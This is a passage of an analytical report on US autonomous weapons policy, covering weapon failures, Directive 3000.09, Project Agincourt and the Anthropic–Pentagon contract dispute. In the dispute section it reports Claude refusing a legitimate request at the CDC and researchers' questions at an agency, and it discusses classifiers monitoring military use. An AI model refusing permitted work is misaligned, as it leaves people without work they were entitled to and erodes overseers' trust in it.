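One objection is that armed forces have not been slow. The US Navy has carried Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles close to the ship, since 1980. In automatic mode, Phalanx finds, tracks and fires at targets by itself. The Aegis combat system, at sea since 1983, can also engage automatically, within limits on speed, altitude and course that the crew sets beforehand. The Harpy has hunted radars without supervision for almost as long. Steckler makes a similar point about newer drones, whose terminal guidance and target recognition build on ideas that American weapons have used for decades. He thinks the difference is in scale and cost.

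The objection is correct that unpredictability has not kept armed forces from fielding autonomous weapons. But the tasks these weapons perform are broadly similar.

Phalanx and Aegis identify missiles mainly from speed, height and course, which radar measures directly. Very few harmless objects fly straight at a warship just above the waves at close to the speed of sound. The crew decides when to switch on the automatic mode and can keep friendly aircraft away while it is running. A missile that appears over the horizon may leave less than a minute to respond, so waiting for a person to decide could lead to the loss of the ship. The Navy can also test the Phalanx gun repeatedly against target drones that behave much like the real threat.

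The Harpy attacks in enemy territory, with no crew nearby to supervise it. It can find an air-defence radar without interpreting a scene because the radar transmits a signal that few civilian objects emit. But it can't detect whether the radar stands beside a hospital, and an enemy can defeat it by switching the radar off.

Even these narrow tasks have produced accidents. During a 1989 exercise, a Phalanx on the USS El Paso hit a target drone, then fired again as the wreckage fell, and some of the rounds killed an officer aboard the USS Iwo Jima. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Phalanx on the USS Jarrett fired at chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar, and hit the battleship USS Missouri, which had released it. In both cases the weapon fired at an object that met its criteria for a threat but wasn't one, and a friendly ship was in the line of fire. Patriot had the same weakness in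 2003, when it did a similar job with many allied aircraft overhead.

A drone boat on patrol has a much broader task. It has to tell a warship from a fishing boat through spray, follow the rules of navigation, keep clear of other drones and cope with a tow rope. If broad tasks are what slow deployment, autonomy should spread soonest in defence against missiles and drones, and more slowly in weapons that search for targets among civilians. Replicator's second phase fits this pattern because it turned from attack drones to defences against drones. The Pentagon announced the phase's first purchase in January 2026. This is weak evidence, though, because the growing threat from enemy drones would have pushed the Pentagon towards such defences anyway.

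### Project Agincourt and the planned command

In a speech at the Quantico Marine base on 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a plan to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a single headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. A team called Project Agincourt is to build the command within a year. Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the team, with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, as his deputy.

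Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained the timetable that they issued on 30 November.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services to create careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on powers over purchasing and other powers like those of a service |
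| 7 January 2027 | Nominate a commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

The plan deals with several of the problems that hampered Replicator. A permanent command could write doctrine, train specialists and make one office responsible for both a drone and its munition. But the plan may not solve the funding problem because, according to the National Law Review, most funds for buying weapons appear likely to stay with the Army, Navy and Air Force, as they did under Replicator.

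The plan also does not reduce the number of trials needed to show that a weapon is reliable. There are 305 days between the memo and the October deadline. Ten trials a day would give 3,050, just enough to support the one-in-1,000 claim for one weapon in one set of conditions, provided that nothing fails and nobody changes the software. The deadline applies only to the headquarters, so the command can meet it without proving that any autonomous system is reliable. The Army has set itself the harder target of speeding up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and artillery by fiscal year 2028.

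Sources disagree about how much of this requires action by Congress. Vincent reports that Congress must authorise a new combatant command by statute. According to the National Law Review, the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. In either case, the Senate must confirm the four-star commander. The budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants, similar to those of Special Operations Command, may also require legislation.

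The Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed something similar, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, in section 917 of its defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The command would have its own budget line and career fields but narrower purchasing powers than Hegseth wants. It would also have authority over operational testing, so the people under pressure to field drones quickly would also decide whether the drones work. When the National Law Review described the provision, only the Senate's bill contained it. If Congress passes nothing, under the November memo Hegseth would instead delegate the powers he already has.

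## The American rules on autonomous weapons

Any autonomous weapon that the planned command sends to troops will have to comply with Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. Because the directive is internal policy, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. President Trump ordered it to do so in June 2026.

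The original version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) aimed to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. It defines failure broadly, including coding errors, malfunctions, human error, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps this purpose and adds that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. The addition was evidently meant to rule out the reading that a weapon could satisfy the policy by never firing.

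### Testing and human judgment

The testing rules apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. Under the 2023 text:

- The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses practicable countermeasures.
- It must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.
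- Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram any AI on new data.
- After fielding, the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests.

The rule on reprogramming fits Maven's experience in Ukraine, where retraining on new images raised scores that had collapsed in the snow.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. The 2012 version required measures to "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated, while the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence" that they will. The newer wording is more realistic, because no number of trials can rule out every failure, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is enough. One programme could accept an armed boat after 299 trials without a failure, while another could require 2,995.

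The directive's best-known phrase requires weapons designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A captain who switches Phalanx to automatic mode because missiles are approaching has used judgment, even though the gun then picks its own targets.

According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, "appropriate levels" has no formal or agreed definition. American diplomats at the United Nations described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how the weapon operates. For example, a rule that gave operators time to study every target would be unworkable for a ship with less than a minute to respond.

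The vagueness also makes the rule hard to enforce. The services must train operators in exercising this judgment and certify that they have done so, but the directive sets no minimum time per target and no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise. If an American operator spent 20 seconds approving each of a weapon's targets, as officers reportedly did with Lavender's targets in Gaza, it would be hard to show that this broke the rule.

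### The senior review and its exemptions

Some autonomous weapons also need the approval of senior officials at two stages.

1. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check the design, the test plans, the risks to people and objects that are not targets, and a preliminary legal review.
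2. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research and engineering. The three officials check the testing, the operators' training, a completed legal review, and the arrangements for monitoring changes in the environment, the data and the way troops use the weapon.

An approval covers only the conditions the officials considered. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. This clause, which the 2012 version lacked, is the closest the directive comes to a rule on distribution shift. If officials approved a drone that hunts for missile launchers in the desert, a version adapted for forests would need another review. It is less clear what should happen if the enemy repaints its launchers every month, since each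 change is small but the launchers may soon look nothing like the test images.

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from the senior review, but not from testing. The table shows how those exemptions apply to weapons like those in the earlier cases.

| Weapon | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|
| Drone with terminal guidance, after a pilot picks the target | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
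| Phalanx, Aegis or Patriot in automatic mode | No, if operators supervise it and it defends a crewed ship or base against fast or massed attacks |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed vessel from drones | No, under an exemption added in 2023 |
| Automatic jammer aimed at equipment | No, because it is non-lethal and non-kinetic |
| Harpy-type munition that finds its own radars | Yes |
| Lethal weapon that selects people as targets by itself | Yes |

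A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the review too, even if commanders expect to use only the semi-autonomous one. This rule could apply to Anduril's Altius drone. Just Security reports that the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but that in practice an operator decides whether it attacks. The Pentagon has not said publicly whether it counts that ability as an autonomous mode.

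The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on a human having selected a "specific target group". Just Security gives an example where this is doubtful. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. At 30 km/h, each could have travelled 10 kilometres, leaving an area of about 314 square kilometres to search. Although the commander chose a particular group, a swarm searching that whole area for tanks is in effect looking for a class of target, which would make it an autonomous weapon.

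The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or software that is not a weapon system. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, said other policies already covered cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 waiver clause made an exception for the legal review, which was still required. The 2023 clause omits that exception, although another paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews.

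### Why the directive is not a ban

The directive bans no autonomous weapons, although people often describe it as a ban. A weapon that passes the senior review may go ahead, even a lethal one that selects people as targets, provided it complies with the law of war.

The 2023 revision did not change this. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 original, describes it as the first major update in the introduction to his annotated edition. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, and gained a flow chart and a working group to help officials through the review. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that these additions turned a vague process into one that programmes could follow, without major new limits on the weapons. Human Rights Watch wanted much tighter rules, and its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) also found that the revision did not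 radically change the policy.

Some people may believe that autonomous weapons are banned because none is known to have been approved. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The Pentagon was still "largely unforthcoming" on the subject in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

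Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and says there are no known reports to the contrary. The review may have deterred the armed services from proposing such weapons, or they may have had none ready. The Pentagon may also have approved some in secret.

### The orders of 2026

In January 2026 a Pentagon memo on AI strategy called for an "AI-first" fighting force. It also ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). This requirement led to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Arms Control Association read the order as implying that the Pentagon would reconsider its earlier restraints.

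The contract rule limits what suppliers can forbid. It did not itself amend the directive, which restricts the Pentagon's own conduct. The two are connected because a lawful weapon can still fail the senior review. If the Pentagon dropped the review, a supplier that had agreed to any lawful use would have no contractual ground to object.

Bloomberg described the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine as giving AI a broader role in setting targets. The doctrine mainly covers how staff choose targets before anyone fires, a stage that the directive mostly does not regulate.

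The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive rewritten on 5 June. It gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, and requires a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before.

NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Yet it also requires rigorous testing and orders officials to submit standard test methods within 120 days. All AI that agencies adopt must be reliable, meaning that it works without failure under given conditions, and robust, meaning that it maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including those its makers did not intend.

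Taken literally, the memorandum's requirement for robustness goes further than the 2023 directive, whose principle of reliability calls for testing AI within its defined uses. An image model that works in the desert but fails in snow might be reliable under NSPM-11 without being robust. Checking for robustness means testing in conditions nobody planned for, which is slow. An agency that takes this requirement seriously will therefore find it harder to follow the memorandum's section on speed.

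NSPM-11 calls for AI that respects the chain of command and criticises rivals for showing "little regard for appropriate human oversight", though it never uses the phrase "human judgment". A weapon that a commander had properly authorised could respect the chain of command even if nobody checked its individual targets. But the memorandum doesn't instruct Hegseth to remove "human judgment" from the directive, so its effect depends on what he writes.

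Searches on 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no reliable report that the Pentagon had issued the new directive, though it may have done so without publicity. The Project Agincourt milestones that Vincent reported on 2 December don't mention a new directive either. Until a new text appears, nobody outside the department can tell whether the senior review has survived.

### The people who carry out the checks

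Staff cuts can weaken a safeguard without any change to its wording. Under the directive, the Pentagon's operational testing office sets standards for realistic trials, judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them, and decides what data the services must collect after fielding. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, though its duties under the directive stayed the same. Only part of the cut has since been reversed. Some of the 126 posts may have been vacant, so fewer than 96 people may have left.

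A GAO review published on 14 October 2026 gives a rare view inside the Pentagon's AI projects, of which there are more than 300. GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI weapon or tool. This account comes from an NPR story on KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

| Answer | Officials, out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
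| The requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| Did not know whether anyone would monitor the project after deployment | 3 |

The first answer is not necessarily bad news, since a team that has found risks has at least looked for them. The third is more worrying, because a weapon that its makers stop watching can meet new conditions without anyone noticing. But the sample is very small. Even if GAO had picked the ten projects at random, three answers out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Some projects were also at an early stage, when it may be reasonable not to have decided who will do the monitoring.

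The tenets are also weaker than the directive. They come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memo shows what the department wants but doesn't have the force of an instruction. For weapons, the directive separately requires monitoring, so "don't know" would be a more serious answer from a weapon programme than from one building an office tool. NPR's account doesn't break down the answers by type of project.

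GAO also found that the division that teaches the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. This is firmer evidence than the survey because it is a count of posts and doesn't depend on a sample. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the understaffing and clarify the responsibilities of the office that oversees AI, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

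### The cost of delay and the cost of error

One argument for fielding new weapons quickly is that they could protect people. When Hegseth announced the autonomous warfare command, he argued that war was changing faster than the process that supports it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The same report cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Soldiers may die while waiting a year for a defence against drones, and accident reports will not attribute their deaths to the delay.

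NSPM-11 warns that competitors are already deploying autonomous technology. Just Security gives the example of the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence describes as able to select and attack targets without an operator. That description comes from Russia's enemy, and it doesn't show how often the V2U picks the right target. Fielding a worse weapon sooner isn't necessarily an advantage, but an army that waits for a perfect weapon misses the experience it could have gained by using an imperfect one.

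Hegseth made this argument part of the procedure for defences against drones. In a memo signed on 28 September, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Officials must use test results from other services to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat, and can give interim approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk.

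A week after NSPM-11 appeared, Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter to Hegseth that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that host countries might respond by restricting American bases or overflights (Gallego, 2026). That possibility gives an enemy a reason to cause such an incident. The enemy could exploit a weakness in an American weapon during peacetime, rather than saving it for a battle, and make the weapon hit a host country's civilians so that the country would expel American forces.

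Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. His letter cites no case of an enemy provoking an incident in this way. His claim that an enemy could exploit weaknesses in these weapons is well supported, since decoys and jamming already do this to other weapons, but the political consequences he describes are a forecast.

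Each side warns of deaths that the other's policy might cause, so the better policy depends on the weapon and the place. Suppose drones kill two soldiers a month at a base, and a new automatic defence would prevent half of those deaths. If the army tested it for six more months, six more soldiers would die. Suppose also that the testing would reveal a fault that gives the defence a 10% chance of shooting down a transport aircraft carrying 40 people, an expected loss of four lives. On these invented numbers, the army should install the defence now. At a base with more air traffic, where the chance is 20%, the expected loss is eight lives and the army should test first. The case for testing is stronger if an accident would also close the base, as Gallego fears.

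Interim approval could suit this situation, because it would let the army protect the quiet base while it kept testing for the busy one. Reusing old test results is riskier, because two commanders may face the same enemy drone in very different surroundings. Patriot, for example, became far more dangerous when the sky was full of friendly flights. The memo allows a new safety review when a material change creates new risk, so a review here would depend on whether officials count a busier sky as such a change.

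### Which failures the rules would have caught

Several of the failures predate the directive, but we can still ask what its 2023 text would have required in each case.

| Failure | Most relevant rule | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot's clock error, 1991 | Monitor changes in how troops use the weapon | Only if officials had also told crews when to reboot |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Realistic tests and operator training | Probably, if officials had insisted on repairing the faults |
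| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Look for unanticipated behaviour | Uncertain, because trials might not reproduce the interference |
| Switchblade under jamming in Ukraine | Test against practicable countermeasures | Probably, if the jamming in the tests had been heavy enough |
| Towed drone boat, 2025 | None, if the boat was unarmed | No |
| School in Minab, 2026 | None that checks target records | No |

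As far as public information shows, none of these cases would have required the senior review. Patriot's automatic mode generally falls under the exemption for defending bases. This is a significant gap, because the review requires three officials to confirm that a weapon's design and intended use account for risks to anything that isn't a target, such as friendly aircraft returning to base. Patriot would have had to pass tests, but it would not have needed that confirmation.

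Good rules on testing also do little if nobody acts on the results, as happened with Patriot. The directive has required tests against adaptive enemies since 2012, but ten years later the Switchblade was still not ready for Russian jamming.

The directive would more clearly have helped with the drone boat if it had applied. For armed systems, it requires transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The designers of an armed boat would therefore have had to address in advance the two problems that engineers fixed only after the towboat capsized.

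This record can't show whether the senior review prevents failures, because it contains no American weapon known to have required it. The review may have kept dangerous weapons out of service, or there may have been none to stop. Its value will become clearer when the services propose weapons that search for their own targets over a wide area. However, they may do so under the new directive, and by then the review may no longer exist in its present form.

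Software like Maven presents a different problem, because it influences which targets people attack but isn't a weapon system. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software and weapons used to find and strike a target as a weapon system. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change".

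Such a rule might have helped at Minab if it had required realistic tests of how planners use the software. Testers could have put out-of-date records into an exercise and counted how many planners dismissed the warnings. A rule that covered only the accuracy of the software's models would have missed the error, which was in a record that people had made. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass the bill, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain.

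## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also restrict how the military uses its software by writing limits into the contract. Anthropic did this with Claude, and in early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that it remove the limits.

### From the contract to the designation

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Her ruling, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out most of this history. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

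In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

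At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the next day, and the military kept using Claude, including in Maven.

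Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The reliability argument

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance because it is "incompatible with democratic values". He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's leading models "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he supported the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine. He also said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had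 not accepted.

A more accurate model would weaken the objection to autonomous weapons, because the weapons would hit fewer wrong targets. It would not weaken the objection to surveillance, and might strengthen it, because the government could assemble better files on more people.

Amodei's statement contains no failure rates or test results. In a January email to Michael, he wrote that the proposed limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Transformer argues that general-purpose models would probably need extensive training on battlefield data, and tests built from scratch, before anyone could predict where they would fail in combat. The argument therefore rests mostly on missing evidence, which is a sound reason not to use a model in a weapon yet but doesn't show how unreliable Claude would be.

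A ban on all fully autonomous weapons also fits the argument loosely, because some weapons' tasks tolerate more errors than others.

The Pentagon also had reason to doubt that good test results would settle the dispute. Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A January essay by Amodei had discussed autonomous weapons, as well as surveillance, under the heading "AI-enabled totalitarianism". These objections are moral and political, so even a perfectly reliable weapon would not remove them. Still, Anthropic doesn't seem to oppose the technology itself. Transformer reports that the company made a pitch in a $100 million Pentagon competition for voice-controlled drone swarms.

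### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that a supplier should not decide how the military uses its technology. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Unlike a company's chief executive, a president who uses weapons recklessly can be voted out. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, argues that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful uses. A weapon containing software from ten companies might come with ten sets of terms, and no commander could be expected to know them all.

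The Pentagon denied that it wanted to do what Anthropic had prohibited. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, the limits would have barely restricted what it wanted to do at the time. But a military might reasonably refuse to promise a supplier what it won't do in a future war.

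The other argument is that commanders need tools that nobody can withdraw during a battle. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A warship with less than a minute to stop a missile would not have time to call.

Michael went further in his memo justifying the designation, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation and that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data. The evidence before Lin contradicted both claims. Anthropic cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivery, and the model does not change by itself. Distribution shift can still make a fixed model less accurate, whichever company supplied it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" AI.

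A more plausible worry is that Claude's training might lead it to refuse a legitimate request. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem.

Both sides therefore feared that Claude would behave unpredictably. Anthropic feared that it would help attack the wrong target, and the Pentagon feared that it would refuse to help even when the target was correct. Lin found that the contract's limits were "purely contractual" and had no effect on how the model responds, so deleting them would not reduce either danger.

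Testing could help with both, and refusals are much cheaper to test than attacks. A one-in-1,000 claim about refusals needs roughly 3,000 trials, which evaluators could run on a computer without aircraft or ammunition. The Pentagon already tests each Claude model on prompts that imitate real work before approving it.

### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had used two laws for the designation, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results.

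| | District court, California | Court of appeals, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August) | Upheld, 2–1 (25 September) |

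Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled in August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, though she added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the FASCSA designation. In reasoning quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI in wartime.

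In the appeals court's final ruling, the majority thought it reasonable to worry that soldiers might die if Claude stopped cooperating during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would break its terms. Lin interpreted the second incident differently, finding that the record did not explain what an Anthropic executive had questioned and that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection. The dissenting appeals judge thought that FASCSA, too, required malicious intent.

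Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority relied on how Anthropic trains Claude, because that training could constrain military operations even if the company has no access to the model afterwards. By that reasoning, nearly any model trained to refuse some requests could count as a risk.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. Until the court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts under FASCSA.

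### OpenAI's cloud-only condition

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's order. OpenAI says its technology may not "direct autonomous weapons systems", which sounds like Anthropic's limit, but the contract language in its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is narrower. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" and rules out independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so this clause might permit many autonomous weapons.

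OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the policies in force when they signed it, even if those policies later change. The published clause on testing cites the directive by its 2023 date, but the clause on human control gives no date. The missing date could matter now that Trump has ordered a new directive. OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract.

OpenAI also points out that its models run in data centres, not on "edge devices" such as a drone's own computer. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board.

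This is true of the last seconds of many attacks, when a slow answer from a data centre could make a drone miss a moving truck and jamming could cut the drone off. But other steps allow more time, and some need no connection after launch.

| Step | Would the cloud-only condition keep an OpenAI model out? |
|---|---|
| Steer a drone through jamming to impact | Yes |
| Identify vehicles in a drone's video | Only when the link is down or too slow |
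| Choose targets from intelligence reports | No |
| Assign a drone or missile to each target | No |
| Send the coordinates and order the launch | No |

Suppose an OpenAI model in a data centre picks a building from satellite images and sends its coordinates to a missile, which launches without anyone's approval. The missile needs no AI on board to reach a fixed point. Together, the model and the missile form an autonomous weapon system, even though the model never left the cloud. The condition that the model stay in the cloud mainly determines which part of the attack it can carry out.

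Anthropic also rejected the distinction between cloud and edge. Transformer cites a report in The Atlantic that described the boundary as a gradient, because battlefield drones can connect to data centres and the military will want to keep those connections working.

One advantage of keeping the models in the cloud is that OpenAI can monitor them. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, whereas OpenAI runs classifiers (software that flags prohibited requests) and has staff with security clearances working on the project. But a request to rank 50 buildings by military value looks the same whether an officer will study the ranking or a program will pass it straight to a launcher. A source quoted by The Verge, whose report Transformer summarises, said the classifiers could neither confirm that a person had reviewed a target nor block an action that the government considered legal.

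The arrangement also weakens one of the Pentagon's arguments against Anthropic. A company that runs and updates the safety software around a live model can interrupt an operation more easily than one that has handed its model over. The Pentagon still accepted OpenAI's terms, which suggests it cared more about the words "all lawful purposes" than about a supplier's technical ability to intervene. But unpublished parts of the contract may limit that ability.

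### Contracts as a safeguard

Anthropic's limits lasted as long as the Pentagon accepted them. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials were preparing in September to move all classified AI work to other companies' models. In November, Michael said in a CNBC interview, reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

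A company's refusal can keep its model out of a weapon, but it doesn't make the weapon more reliable, and the replacement model may be worse. If five suppliers could do the job and each independently had an 80% chance of insisting on a limit, the Pentagon would still have a 67% chance of finding at least one that didn't (1 − 0.8⁵). A limit set by legislation or the Pentagon's own directive would apply to every supplier's product. OpenAI supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

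Refusing has also become riskier. Seventeen former officials argued in a brief, described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted over a contract term, not public criticism. This strengthens the concern, because a supplier could be designated for a limit it had never mentioned in public. Anthropic, which listed on the stock market in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, could afford the fight, but a small company that depends on defence contracts would probably have to give way.

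Neither company's published terms set a minimum reliability for a model. OpenAI's contract requires "rigorous" testing in realistic conditions, as the directive already does, but the published excerpts don't entitle OpenAI to see the results. A contract could specify a maximum failure rate, the conditions of the trials and who checks them. Once a weapon passed, commanders could use it without calling the supplier for permission, which would address one of the Pentagon's complaints. But if the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a supplier that insisted on such a clause might also risk a designation.

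## Predictability in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Pentagon contracts and directives cover only the American military. Limiting other countries' autonomous weapons would need an international agreement, and governments have been discussing one in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They adopted the Convention in 1980 to restrict or ban weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

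The 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains. They agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995. When talks on landmines stalled, frustrated governments negotiated the Ottawa Convention outside the UN process, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). The United States never ratified the convention.

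### What governments agreed in 2026

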